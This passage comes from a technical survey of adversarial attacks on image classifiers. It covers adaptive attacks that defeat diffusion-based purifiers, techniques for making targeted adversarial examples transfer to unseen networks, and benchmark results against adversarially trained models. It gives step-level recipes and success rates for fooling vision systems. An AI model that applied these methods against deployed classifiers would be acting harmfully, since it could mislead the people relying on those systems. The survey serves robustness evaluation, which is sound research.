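The full-gradient attack is untargeted and uses the classifier's output loss, with no feature or centre loss. With the earlier code, a full-gradient attack had left DiffPure at 36.91% on the any-of-ten measure. The improvement over that result came mostly from better gradients. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attack with accurate gradients exploits the diffusion model itself, steering it to produce images that the classifier gets wrong.

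*DiffAttack* (2023) comes closest to using a feature loss. It adds a loss on the purifier's intermediate images to the classification loss, to disrupt the reconstruction. Unlike feature matching, it does not target the features of a chosen class. The added loss brought no clear benefit once the gradients were correct. Under majority voting, it made no difference on DiffPure and gained 2.35 points on GDMP, or six images. On ImageNet, with a different classifier, it left DiffPure's accuracy 9.4 points higher than the plain full-gradient attack did.

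An attacker could instead match the classifier's features after purification, averaging over the purifier's noise, but none of these evaluations included that attack. It would still need accurate gradients through the diffusion model, so changing the loss would not remove the main difficulty.

A purifier can seem much more robust than it is if the attack used to test it omits some of its gradients. MimicDiffusion generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The MimicDiffusion paper reported about 92% accuracy under adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, but that attack did not compute gradients through the guidance. When Kassis and colleagues included those gradients, the classifier got at least one of 128 purified copies wrong for more than 95% of pictures. Majority voting raised accuracy only to 26–28%.

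To defeat majority voting, Kassis and colleagues also used smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise does not easily hide. Instead of setting a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, this attack limits LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that compares the features of the original and altered pictures. The feature distance keeps the altered picture close to the original, while the classifier's output loss drives the attack. Even with majority voting, neither purifier kept accuracy above 3.13% on CIFAR-10 or 0.39% on ImageNet.

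Other recent tests are smaller. *TARO* (2026) applied the same kind of smooth attack to 64 CIFAR-10 pictures and found 0.0% accuracy for one-step denoising and for a version of DiffPure. The paper's own purifier did better, but its developers ran the test themselves. In *Keep It Real* (2025), projected gradient descent with averaging at 8/255 reduced a weaker nine-step purifier to 14.1% worst-case accuracy (nine of 64 pictures). That attack ran for two days on two high-end graphics processors.

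Results for new purifiers still depend heavily on how they are tested. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites one re-evaluation in which diffusion purification had a robust accuracy of 45.83%, well above the worst-case figures from DiffBreak. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes another purifier, acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models and cites evidence that projected gradient descent with averaging is more effective. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to keep its results comparable with those for adversarial training.

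## What makes a targeted example work on a model the attacker has not seen?

Targeted examples can succeed almost every time on their source model and still fail on other networks. In *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024) made examples on ResNet-50 with the logit loss, random resizing and 300 steps. Of these examples, 98.2% reached the chosen class on ResNet-50, but on two other ImageNet networks, DenseNet-121 and Xception, only 81.9% and 13.2% did. The attack had overfitted, meaning that much of the perturbation worked only because of details peculiar to ResNet-50.

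Most remedies deliberately make the attack's task harder. At every step they change the picture or the source model at random, so that only a perturbation that works under many conditions keeps lowering the loss:

$$\min_{x'}\ \mathbb E_r\big[L\big(f_r(T_r(x')),t\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $T_r$ is a random change to the picture, and $f_r$ is the source model with a random change to its features or weights. Methods that keep a search from fitting one case too closely are called regularisation. The loss $L$ can be an ordinary output loss even when the random changes happen deep inside the network, so an attack that alters features need not use a feature loss.

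### Varying the picture

Random resizing is the simplest change to the picture, and most later attacks include it. Object-based diverse input (ODI), published in 2022, changes the picture much more. At each step it draws the altered picture $x'$ on the surface of a randomly chosen 3D object, renders the object as a new picture, and lowers the targeted loss $L(f(R_r(x')),t)$, where $R_r$ is the random rendering. The attack needs no extra pictures or training, but rendering is slow. In Liang and colleagues' tests, ODI took 4.38 seconds per picture, against 1.23 seconds for random resizing.

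The self-universality attack uses crops of the picture itself. Its idea is that a perturbation that works on many parts of one picture will probably work on many networks too. At each step it takes a random crop, enlarges it to full size and minimises

$$L(f(x'),t)+L(f(x'_{crop}),t)-\lambda\cos\big(\phi(x'),\phi(x'_{crop})\big)$$

The last term is a loss on features, but it contains no features of the target class, so it acts as a regulariser and only the output loss moves the example towards the target. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) aims for self-universality without a feature term by rescaling and rotating the image, partly block by block. It reports a 19.8% improvement in average targeted success over earlier transformations, while taking 36% as long to run.

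Zeng, Cui and colleagues, in *Everywhere Attack*, trace many failures to where networks look for the target. They used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that contribute most to a class's score. In one cross-entropy example aimed at the class "marmoset", VGG-16 relied on the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50 looked for the animal in the lower right of the picture. The attacker cannot know where the victim will look, so the Everywhere attack tries to put the target in many places at once:

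1. Divide the altered picture into a 4 by 4 grid.
2. Choose nine of the sixteen blocks at random and make nine new pictures, each with one block in its original place and the dataset's average colour everywhere else.
3. Add the whole picture and lower the same targeted loss on all ten.

The Everywhere attack works with any output loss. With ResNet-50 as the source model and four victim models, it raised the average targeted success rate from 21.1% to 36.8% for cross-entropy and from 38.6% to 49.7% for the logit loss. With Inception v3 as the source, the success rate for the logit loss rose from 2.1% to 8.4%. All versions ran for 200 steps, but each Everywhere step processes ten images instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

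To test their explanation, Zeng and colleagues measured how much of the area that matters to the victim also matters to the source. With VGG-16 as the source and cross-entropy as the loss, the Everywhere attack raised this share from 38% to 65% for ResNet-50 and from 25% to 50% for Inception v3. The measure would reach 100% if the source's area covered the whole picture, so the increase shows that the target's features spread out, which is what the attack is designed to do. In perturbations made from a plain grey picture for the class "chickadee", the logit loss produced one large bird, and adding the Everywhere attack produced at least four small ones.

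### Disturbing the features

Clean Feature Mixup, published in 2023, makes its random changes inside the source model. As the altered picture passes through the network, the attack mixes its features at some layers with stored features of other, unaltered pictures:

$$z'=(1-\alpha)\odot z+\alpha\odot z^{c}$$

Here $z$ denotes the altered picture's features at a layer, $z^c$ denotes those of another picture, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Each feature channel has its own random ratio in $\alpha$. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the ratios ranged from 0 to 0.75, so on average 37.5% of a mixed channel came from the other picture. Each eligible layer had a 10% chance of mixing at each step. Early layers were ineligible because their features already vary a lot when the input changes.

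The loss is still the logit loss at the end of the network. The other picture's features move the output away from the target, so the perturbation has to be strong enough to reach the target despite them. The attacker needs a few other pictures, which do not have to show the target class, but does not have to train anything.

Feature Tuning Mixup, Liang and colleagues' own attack, adds noise that learns to resist the perturbation:

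$$\min_{x'}\max_{\Delta}\ L\big(f(x';\Delta),t\big),\qquad \bar z=z+\beta\|z\|\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The attack adds the noise $\Delta$ to the features before any mixing. With $\beta=0.01$, the noise is 1% of the length of the features. This is adversarial training with the roles reversed, since the example is now trained to withstand changes to the network's features that counter it. One backward pass gives the gradients for both the example and the noise. The attack then updates the example to lower the loss and the noise to raise it, but updates the noise only at the layers chosen for that step. The noise carries over to the next step, so the attack does not have to learn it from scratch.

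Liang and colleagues compared these attacks on 1,000 pictures at a budget of 16/255, using the logit loss, momentum and sign steps for all of them. Some victims were vision transformers, a newer kind of network that divides a picture into patches and compares them with each other. The averages below leave out the source model, which the paper's own averages for convolutional networks include:

| Attack | ResNet-50 to nine convolutional networks | ResNet-50 to five transformers | Inception v3 to nine convolutional networks | Seconds per picture on ResNet-50 |
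|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing | 44.0% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 1.23 |
| Self-universality | 48.5% | 6.9% | 9.6% | 2.21 |
| ODI | 66.0% | 20.4% | 21.7% | 4.38 |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 72.0% | 21.8% | 32.9% | 1.39 |
| Feature Tuning Mixup | 75.1% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 1.54 |
| Feature Tuning Mixup, two copies of the source | 77.4% | 29.8% | 46.2% | 2.92 |

Clean Feature Mixup differs from the random-resizing baseline only in the mixing, which added 28 percentage points in the first column and took 13% more time. Since both attacks use the logit loss, a feature loss cannot explain the gain. The learned noise adds only about three to five points. It helps most on victims unlike the source, such as Inception v4, where the rate rose from 59.3% to 66.6%. On ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, plain mixing did slightly better.

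The source model must still be able to recognise pictures when its features are disturbed. When Liang and colleagues mixed features at every eligible layer on every step, the source model's accuracy on clean pictures fell to 3.8%, and the attack almost never succeeded.

### Removing weights at random

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA*, argue that targeted examples transfer badly because they depend on too few of the source model's weights. To test this, they estimated the importance of each weight $\theta_i$ to a finished example as

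$$I(\theta_i)=\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta_i^2}\,\theta_i^2$$

which approximates how much the loss would change without that weight. Removing the least important 0.5% of ResNet-50's weights made almost no difference to success on ResNet-50. Removing the most important 0.5% reduced it sharply. The table sets those results beside average transfer rates to five transformers and CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text:

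| Attack | Success on ResNet-50, all weights | Success on ResNet-50, top 0.5% removed | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing | 98.7% | 28.6% | 9.2% |
| ODI | 98.9% | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 98.0% | 51.3% | 32.2% |
| RaPA | 98.2% | 64.5% | 45.0% |

Some fall is expected, because the test removes the weights that matter most to that example. ODI doesn't fit the explanation well, because its examples depended more heavily on a few weights than those made with random resizing, yet transferred far better. Reliance on a few weights may be one cause of overfitting, but it cannot be the only one.

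RaPA sets each weight in the source model's linear and normalisation layers to zero with a small probability $p$ (5% for ResNet-50), and draws a new random selection for every pass through the network. It keeps the logit loss and needs no extra data or training. With DenseNet-121 as the source, RaPA's average success rate on the same six victim models was 40.3%, compared with 22.8% for Feature Tuning Mixup and 22.3% for Clean Feature Mixup. The comparison is unusually fair because every attack had 1,000 steps and five passes per step.

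Su and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They approximate the average loss over all random selections as

$$\mathbb E_M\big[L(M\odot\theta)\big]\approx L(\theta)+\frac{p(1-p)}2\sum_i I(\theta_i)$$

where $M$ is a random list of ones and zeros that keeps or removes each weight. They conclude that random removal spreads importance evenly over the weights. The derivation is weaker than the experiments. It drops the term $-p\sum_i\theta_i\,\partial L/\partial\theta_i$, which shrinks with $p$ just as the penalty does. The penalty also depends only on total importance, so it can fall without the remaining importance becoming any more even.

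Their measurement of evenness has a similar problem. They use the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all values are equal, and report 0.08 for RaPA, 0.19 for Clean Feature Mixup and 0.30 for random resizing. But they take the exponential of each importance first, so a low coefficient may only mean that the importances are small overall. For example, two weights with importances of 0 and 1 give 0.23, while 0 and 0.1 give 0.025, even though one weight has all the importance in both cases.

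Averaged over 16 networks, examples made on ResNet-50 succeeded 72.4% of the time when RaPA removed weights from both kinds of layer, and 72.1% when it removed them only from the normalisation layers. These layers rescale each feature channel, and removing a channel's scale makes the whole channel constant. This suggests that on ResNet-50, RaPA works largely by switching off random feature channels, which makes it closely related to Clean Feature Mixup.

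Removing the most important weights at each step worked less well than removing none. Removing 1% of the weights gave an average success rate of 0.2%, and removing 0.001% gave 38.9%, compared with 42.0% for random resizing alone.

RaPA's lead over feature mixing also shrinks when the attacker has several source models. With one source, RaPA averaged 45.0% on the six victims and feature mixing averaged 32.2%. With five sources, the averages were 63.3% and 60.7%. Random removal seems to partly substitute for a varied collection of real networks.

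### Competing gradients

Another way to make the task harder is to run a second attack against the first. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient Competition*, generate a targeted and an untargeted example together. At each step, the untargeted attack's gradients hinder the targeted attack, so the targeted perturbation must become strong enough to overcome them. This is again a form of regularisation, with interference that depends on the image instead of random noise.

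The method has another part, spatial distance stretching, which pushes the example into the target class's region of the network's internal space and away from the regions of other classes. This is closer to a feature loss. In the *Appendix for Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2025), the researchers add it to Clean Feature Mixup on its own. The table gives average success rates on eleven victims, with random resizing in every attack and the better of two versions of the stretching term:

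| Source | Clean Feature Mixup | With stretching | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46.0% | 54.1% | 61.7% |
| VGG-16 | 7.2% | 8.5% | 20.9% |
| MobileNet-v3 | 26.5% | 30.1% | 36.0% |
| RegNet | 47.9% | 56.6% | 63.2% |

Stretching adds between one and nine points. The full method does better, but it replaces feature mixing with competing gradients, so the last two columns do not show exactly how much those gradients contribute.

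Some of the gain from stretching may come from a stronger attack on the source model rather than from better generalisation. With VGG-16 as the source, stretching raised success on the source itself from 86.3% to 99.7%. With ResNet-50 as the source, success there was already 99.7% without stretching, but stretching still helped on the other networks.

The full method's extra computation makes the comparison with feature mixing less even. It took 5.7 seconds per picture, about 14 times as long as Clean Feature Mixup's 0.42 seconds. Su and colleagues found that feature mixing also improves with more steps and more passes per step, so part of the difference in performance might disappear if both methods used the same amount of computation.

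### Refining a finished example

Some methods first run an ordinary targeted attack and then improve its result in feature space. In these methods the loss really does depend on intermediate features. The intermediate-level attack treats the change made by the first attack as a direction and pushes further along it. With $x$ for the original picture, $x'$ for the finished example and $x''$ for the refined one, it maximises

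$$\big(\phi(x'')-\phi(x)\big)\cdot\big(\phi(x')-\phi(x)\big)$$

The refined example can move further in feature space than the first one did within the same pixel budget. It needs no guide image because the first attack already supplied the direction.

Feature-space fine-tuning chooses its direction by asking which features support each class. It maximises

$$\big(\bar\Delta^{t}-\beta\,\bar\Delta^{y}\big)\cdot\phi(x''),\qquad\beta=0.2$$

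where $\bar\Delta^t$ is the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the features, averaged over copies of the finished example with random parts masked out. $\bar\Delta^y$ is the same quantity for the true class, computed on the original picture. The refined example therefore strengthens features that favour the target and weakens those that favour the true class.

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, noticed that this refinement tends to circle the edge of a region where the loss is low and flat. Averaging the pictures along the way should land closer to the middle, where small differences between networks matter less. If $x''_i$ is the picture after the $i$-th of $n$ refinement steps, the average is

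$$\bar x=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,n-i}x''_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,n-i}},\qquad\gamma=0.8$$

which gives later pictures more weight. (The published formula leaves out the division, but without it the result would not be a legal picture.) An average of pictures within the perturbation budget is also within the budget, so this step costs the attacker nothing.

They compared the three refinements on random targets at a budget of 16. Unrefined attacks ran for 200 steps, and refined ones for 160 steps followed by ten steps of refinement. These are the targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the source:

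| First attack's loss | Victim | No refinement | Intermediate-level | Feature-space fine-tuning | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Inception v3 | 3.9% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 13.6% |
| Cross-entropy | DenseNet-121 | 44.9% | 61.9% | 60.4% | 66.3% |
| Cross-entropy | VGG-16 | 30.5% | 41.1% | 49.3% | 60.2% |
| Target logit | Inception v3 | 9.1% | 15.7% | 15.8% | 18.7% |
| Target logit | DenseNet-121 | 70.0% | 73.5% | 75.3% | 78.6% |
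| Target logit | VGG-16 | 61.9% | 63.6% | 64.1% | 69.3% |

The intermediate-level attack is the clearest sign in this comparison that a feature loss itself can help. It uses no random masks or averaging, yet it improved results by about two to seven points with the logit loss and by more with cross-entropy.

Feature-space fine-tuning is harder to classify because, for small changes, the target part of its objective is a linear approximation of the target's logit at an intermediate layer. It therefore behaves much like an output loss with a fixed gradient. The random masks regularise that gradient. The averaging method has the highest rates in the table, but Zeng and colleagues also masked larger patches and smoothed the gradients, so the improvement over fine-tuning does not come from averaging alone. None of these refinements requires extra data or a trained network.

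### Training a generator

Like Lei and colleagues' attack on shared encoders, some transfer attacks train a generator $G$ instead of running a new search for each picture. The training usually solves

$$\min_G\ \mathbb E_{x,t}\big[L\big(f(x+G(x,t)),t\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|G(x,t)\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

over a large collection of pictures. The pictures need no labels, but training on the whole ImageNet training set means more than a million of them. Having to find one set of weights that works on so many pictures is itself a form of regularisation.

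Transferable targeted perturbation (TTP), from 2021, trains a separate generator for each combination of source model and target class, so covering ImageNet takes 1,000 generators per source model. Each generator is trained to match the source model's responses to real pictures of the target class, as a group, rather than just to raise that class's score. M3D, from 2023, trains its generator against two source models whose predictions are trained to differ, so the perturbations have to work on both. C-GSP requires less training because it gives one generator the target label as an extra input, although a single generator can cover only a limited number of classes well.

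The benefit of training a generator depends on the perturbation budget. With ResNet-50 as the source and ten target classes, TTP's success rate averaged 64.9% across three victims at a budget of 16, compared with 59.1% for the logit loss followed by averaging. At a budget of 8, TTP fell to 29.5%, slightly below the logit attack at 30.6%, and C-GSP fell from 51.5% to 6.3%. Zeng and colleagues think that generators depend on drawing recognisable patterns of the target class, and that a small budget leaves too little room for these patterns. In a related test at a budget of 16, with the Swin transformer as a fourth victim, Clean Feature Mixup combined with the Everywhere attack reached 75.5% and TTP 59.8%. An attacker can therefore get high success rates without training a generator, but each picture takes longer to attack.

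Liu, Peng and colleagues suggest in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* that earlier multi-class generators lose detail because they receive the target as a one-dimensional list of numbers. Their generator, TGAF, receives a two-dimensional encoding instead. Before training, Stable Diffusion 2, a public image generator, turns a short description of each class into a 64 by 64 grid with four channels. TGAF combines this grid with features of the input image to produce the perturbation. Training hides two random blocks of the perturbation at a time, so that the rest still has to contain enough of the target. It takes ten passes through the ImageNet training set, and the only loss is cross-entropy on the source model.

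TGAF beat CGNC, the strongest earlier generator in the comparison, but the new encoding is only part of the reason. CGNC encodes the target as a list of numbers from CLIP and has its own way of masking the perturbation. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of TGAF with CGNC's masking, which makes it possible to separate the two changes roughly. These averages come from their results for eight target classes, with Inception v3 as the source:

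| Victims | CGNC | TGAF with CGNC's masking | TGAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six convolutional networks | 52.8% | 59.7% | 68.9% |
| Three transformers | 35.1% | 34.6% | 46.3% |

With the same masking, the two-dimensional design gained about seven points on convolutional networks and nothing on transformers. The new masking then added nine points on convolutional networks and twelve on transformers. With ResNet-152 as the source, TGAF without any masking was less than two points ahead of CGNC on convolutional networks and five points behind on transformers. So much of the improvement came from regularisation during training. Like the Everywhere attack, the masking pushes the attacker to place usable pieces of the target in several parts of the picture.

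*Dual-Flow* (2025) uses a pre-trained diffusion model to generate an intermediate perturbation and a lightly fine-tuned one to steer it towards the target, so the attacker needs the source model's gradients only during training.

Liu and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the features of the finished perturbations and the target's class centre. It was 0.67 for TGAF, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 for the two earlier generators. TGAF's perturbations were closest to the class centre even though its cross-entropy loss did not measure that distance.

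## How often do transferred targeted attacks succeed against defended models?

Transferred targeted attacks almost never succeed against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, even when they work well on ordinary networks. The broadest test is the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which used 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, each with a true label and a target chosen in advance. Each targeted attack ran for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and the default source model was ResNet-50.

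The victim models were eight ordinary networks, including ResNet-50 itself, and five defences. One defence was a network trained with a fast form of adversarial training that Wong, Rice and Kolter published in 2020. Three were the purifiers DiffPure, NRP and HGD. HGD is a denoiser that learns to restore the features a classifier would compute from the clean picture. The fifth defence was randomised smoothing.

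The table gives targeted success rates for seven attacks, six of which appeared earlier. The seventh, L2T ("learn to transform"), learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. The third column is the average over the seven ordinary networks other than ResNet-50.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Other ordinary networks | Adversarially trained | HGD | Smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
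| Po+Trip | 100.0% | 6.4% | 0.1% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | 97.3% | 9.2% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logit attack | 57.2% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 32.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.2% | 54.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 54.0% | 0.2% | 56.3% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| M3D | 88.5% | 61.9% | 0.2% | 80.2% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
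| L2T | 100.0% | 77.6% | 0.2% | 86.8% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 2.9% |

On the adversarially trained network, a success rate of 0.1% is one image in 1,000, which is also the rate expected from random guessing, so none of these attacks clearly did better than chance. L2T was twelve times as successful as Po+Trip on the other ordinary networks, but it hit only one more target than Po+Trip on the adversarially trained one. With two hits in 1,000, a true success rate above about 0.7% is unlikely.

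The victim probably could not withstand changes of up to 16/255 from an attacker who had its weights. RobustBench tests ImageNet networks at 4/255, a quarter of that budget. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained a ResNet-50 at 2/255. The network classified 60.6% of clean pictures correctly, but only 13.2% under a white-box attack at 4/255 and 8.2% at 5/255. The attacks in the table therefore most likely fail because they do not transfer.

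Wang and colleagues warn against ranking attacks from different categories, because an attacker can combine them. All the iterative attacks ran for the same number of steps, but the computation per step differed. M3D did slightly better on VGG-16 (89.2%) than on ResNet-50, so its generator may have trained on a different source. These caveats don't affect the result for the adversarially trained network, where every attack failed.

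### Purifiers and smoothing

HGD, a denoiser from 2018, gave no visible protection. Six of the seven attacks reached their targets more often on HGD than on the average ordinary network. A denoiser learns to remove the kinds of noise in its training set, so newer attacks may produce changes that HGD never learned to remove.

The other two purifiers and smoothing blocked nearly all the targeted attacks, but untargeted attacks still often caused errors. The next table shows these results for L2T and for the basic iterative method, which transfers poorly. The untargeted attacks took ten steps.

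| Defence | Basic iterative method, any error | L2T, any error | L2T, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 39.7% | 48.6% | 0.2% |
| HGD | 5.9% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| Smoothing | 26.2% | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 80.2% | 2.7% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 42.1% | 2.9% |

The gap between untargeted and targeted success is widest for NRP. Untargeted L2T caused errors on four in five images, but targeted L2T produced the chosen class on fewer than three in 100. Few of the untargeted errors can have existed before the attack, because NRP's error rate was only 15.3% under a weaker attack. NRP may disrupt the target-class pattern without restoring the original object. That would be a failure for a defender who only wants correct labels, but might be fairly satisfactory for one who fears a particular wrong label.

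Against HGD, the targeted version of L2T succeeded slightly more often than the untargeted version, so the untargeted attack must have missed some errors it could have caused. The most obvious reason is that the untargeted attack ran for only 10 steps, while the targeted attack ran for 300.

None of these attacks accounted for the purifier, so the low success rates against DiffPure apply only to attackers who ignore it. Adaptive attacks with accurate gradients were far more effective against it on CIFAR-10.

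### Errors that were there before the attack

Untargeted success rates on the adversarially trained network are near 40%, but most of these errors have nothing to do with the attack. Adversarial training makes a network less accurate on clean pictures, and an attack that does nothing would score exactly the clean error rate. Wang and colleagues do not report that rate for this network, but their weakest untargeted attacks, which scored between 38.4% and 40%, give a good idea of it. The ResNet-50 trained by Awad and colleagues had a similar clean error rate, 39.4%, although on different pictures.

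Let $c$ be the error rate on clean pictures and $u$ the error rate under attack. If the pictures that were wrong before the attack stay wrong, the share of correctly classified pictures that the attack breaks is

$$\frac{u-c}{1-c}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula with $c=38\%$. All five attacks are untargeted and come from the benchmark.

| Attack | Error on other ordinary networks | Error on the adversarially trained network | Correct pictures broken there |
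|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum method | 34.3% | 40.6% | about 4% |
| MEF | 86.7% | 47.6% | about 15% |
| L2T | 85.5% | 48.6% | about 17% |
| OPS | 96.5% | 60.9% | about 37% |
| DRA | 88.2% | 70.8% | about 53% |

The momentum method appears to do better on the adversarially trained network than on ordinary ones, but it succeeded on only about one in 25 of the images that the adversarially trained network classified correctly. MEF, which searches for regions where the loss is flat, did somewhat better. OPS averages over many random changes to the image and to the transformations applied to it.

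DRA is the most interesting of the five because it mainly changes the source model, fine-tuning it before the attack so that its gradients follow the distribution of real pictures in each class. MEF and DRA caused nearly the same error rates on ordinary networks, but DRA caused errors on more than three times as many correctly classified pictures on the adversarially trained one. DRA also raised the error rate to 85.7% on smoothing and 75.3% on DiffPure. So the choice of source model can matter a great deal against a defended model, at least when any error counts as success.

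### The OPS row

Wang and colleagues also tested OPS as a targeted attack, and its results look very different from all the others. These are its rates on the five defences, next to the highest rate that any other targeted attack from a single source model achieved among those that transform the picture:

| Defence | OPS | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 45.2% | 0.2% |
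| HGD | 70.0% | 86.8% |
| Smoothing | 36.3% | 0.1% |
| NRP | 48.8% | 2.7% |
| DiffPure | 39.1% | 2.9% |

If these figures are right, OPS is the only attack that solves the problem of transferring targeted attacks to defended models. But its targeted success rate averaged only 23.7% on the seven other undefended networks. It would be very strange for an adversarially trained network to be twice as easy to steer towards a chosen class as an undefended one.

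A mix-up between two measures seems more likely. The paper's only success formula is the untargeted one, which counts every wrong label. Most of the targeted results cannot have used it, because the adversarially trained network would then score about 38% with no attack, and almost every attack other than OPS scored between 0.0% and 0.3%. The five OPS figures for defences, however, are about what one would expect if they counted every wrong label. The OPS figures for ordinary networks look like targeted rates.

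This is only an inference from the numbers, and OPS is unusually strong against defences as an untargeted attack. Checking it would require repeating the test and counting only attacks that produce the chosen class. Until that is done, the OPS row is poor evidence that targeted attacks transfer to robust networks.

### Do feature methods beat logit losses?

Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on intermediate features "consistently" do better than attacks on the final logits. They put Po+Trip, Clean Feature Mixup and feature-space fine-tuning on the feature side, and the logit attack and logit calibration on the other. Their own averages over all thirteen victims, which include the source, do not support this:

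| Attack | Where it works | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | Logits | 11.6% |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | Features | 13.3% |
| Logit calibration | Logits | 14.5% |
| Logit attack | Logits | 14.8% |
| Clean Feature Mixup | Mixed features, with a logit loss | 37.7% |

Po+Trip belongs with the logit methods, because it measures distances between lists of logits. Fine-tuning uses features, but it did slightly worse than either logit method. Excluding the source model, ResNet-50, widens the gap, because fine-tuning reached the target on that model far more often than the logit attack did.

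Only Clean Feature Mixup has a clearly higher success rate than the other attacks. It uses an ordinary logit loss, so its lead is good evidence that regularisation helps but does little to show whether a loss on features is better than a loss on logits.

Fine-tuning may have done poorly in the benchmark because of the examples it started from. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, it beat the plain logit attack when it refined examples made with the logit loss, but not when it refined examples made with cross-entropy. The benchmark result would fit this pattern if its fine-tuning also started from cross-entropy examples, but such settings are in the accompanying code rather than the benchmark paper.

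The logit attack did much worse in the benchmark than in earlier reports. On ResNet-50, where it had full access, it reached the target on only 57.2% of pictures, while Liang and colleagues had reported 98.2% for the same loss, source architecture and number of steps. On VGG-16 it reached the target on 22.8%, while Zhao and colleagues had reported 62.7%.

One possible reason is the version of ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues recommend the newest public weights, which were trained with stronger image augmentation and are somewhat more robust. If they used those weights, the older papers had an easier source model. The ranking of the losses could then depend on which weights an attacker downloads, and a difference of one or two points would be weak evidence that one loss is better.

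Two other attacks in the benchmark, BFA and ILPD, show that untargeted success can be a poor predictor of targeted success. BFA averaged 71.6% untargeted, the highest among the attacks with a new loss, but only 4.3% targeted. ILPD averaged 63.3% untargeted and 1.6% targeted. Both attacks disturb the features that support the true class. Weakening the evidence for a dog is enough to cause an error, but it doesn't make the network classify the image as a chosen target such as an airplane.

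In the paper's results, L2T matches or beats the Everywhere attack on all thirteen victims, although L2T was designed for untargeted attacks and the paper's text credits Everywhere with the best results among attacks that transform the picture. The four transformation attacks designed for untargeted use, leaving out OPS, averaged 30.4%, compared with 20.7% for the four designed for targeted use. Varied transformations seem to help both targeted and untargeted attacks, so researchers who compare a new targeted attack only with other targeted ones may be using weak baselines.

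The benchmark's targeted tests do not include the Activation Attack, the Feature Distribution Attack, statistic alignment or class-centre losses, so the benchmark does not show how those losses would perform against these defences. But attacks with very different losses, and very different success rates elsewhere, all succeeded only at chance level on the adversarially trained network, so it is doubtful that a new loss alone would be enough when the source model is an ordinary ResNet-50.

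### Older adversarially trained Inception networks

Many transfer papers report much better results against "adversarially trained" models, but these models are often of a different and weaker kind. The usual four are an Inception v3 trained on one-step adversarial examples and three networks from ensemble adversarial training. Those three are two Inception v3 networks, commonly labelled "ens3" and "ens4" after the size of the ensemble, and an Inception-ResNet v2.

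Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its adversarial examples from other networks whose weights stay fixed. This was meant to prepare a network for transferred attacks and to stop it from learning a defence that works only against its own one-step attack. However, the examples still come from single gradient steps. Those made on fixed networks also do not change in response to what the new network learns, so the training does not search for the new network's remaining weaknesses.

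That probably explains most of the difference from networks trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, which generates a new multi-step attack at every stage of training. Kurakin and colleagues' one-step training had already failed almost completely against an iterative attack. Iterative attacks with momentum and random resizing came later, so ensemble training did not prepare networks for them either.

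These networks are still in use as test victims. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, used all four to test an untargeted attack that changes a picture through a diffusion model. The table gives the error rates for three attacks, with Mixer-B/16, a network that is neither convolutional nor a transformer, as the source:

| Victim | Random resizing | ACA | IDATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 38.3% | 58.6% | 60.6% |
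| Inception v3, one-step training | 31.7% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Inception v3, ens3 | 34.7% | 63.8% | 65.6% |
| Inception v3, ens4 | 31.0% | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble training | 20.5% | 56.9% | 56.5% |

Against random resizing, the three defended Inception v3 networks did only 4 to 7 points better than the ordinary one. Against ACA and IDATA, they did slightly worse. ACA and IDATA do not limit the change to each pixel value, so they fall outside the attacks that the defensive training was meant to resist. The raw error rates also include pictures that the networks misclassify without any attack. That rate was 19.5% for the ordinary Inception v3, and Pan and colleagues do not report it for the defended networks.

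Even so, a high success rate on these victims does not indicate the success rate on a network trained against a strong iterative attack. Readers of a transfer paper should check which network "adversarially trained" refers to before comparing the paper's figures with the benchmark's.

### Robust source models

Each targeted attack in the first table either used an ordinary source model or gave no sign of using a robust one. An attacker who expects an adversarially trained victim could use an adversarially trained source model instead.

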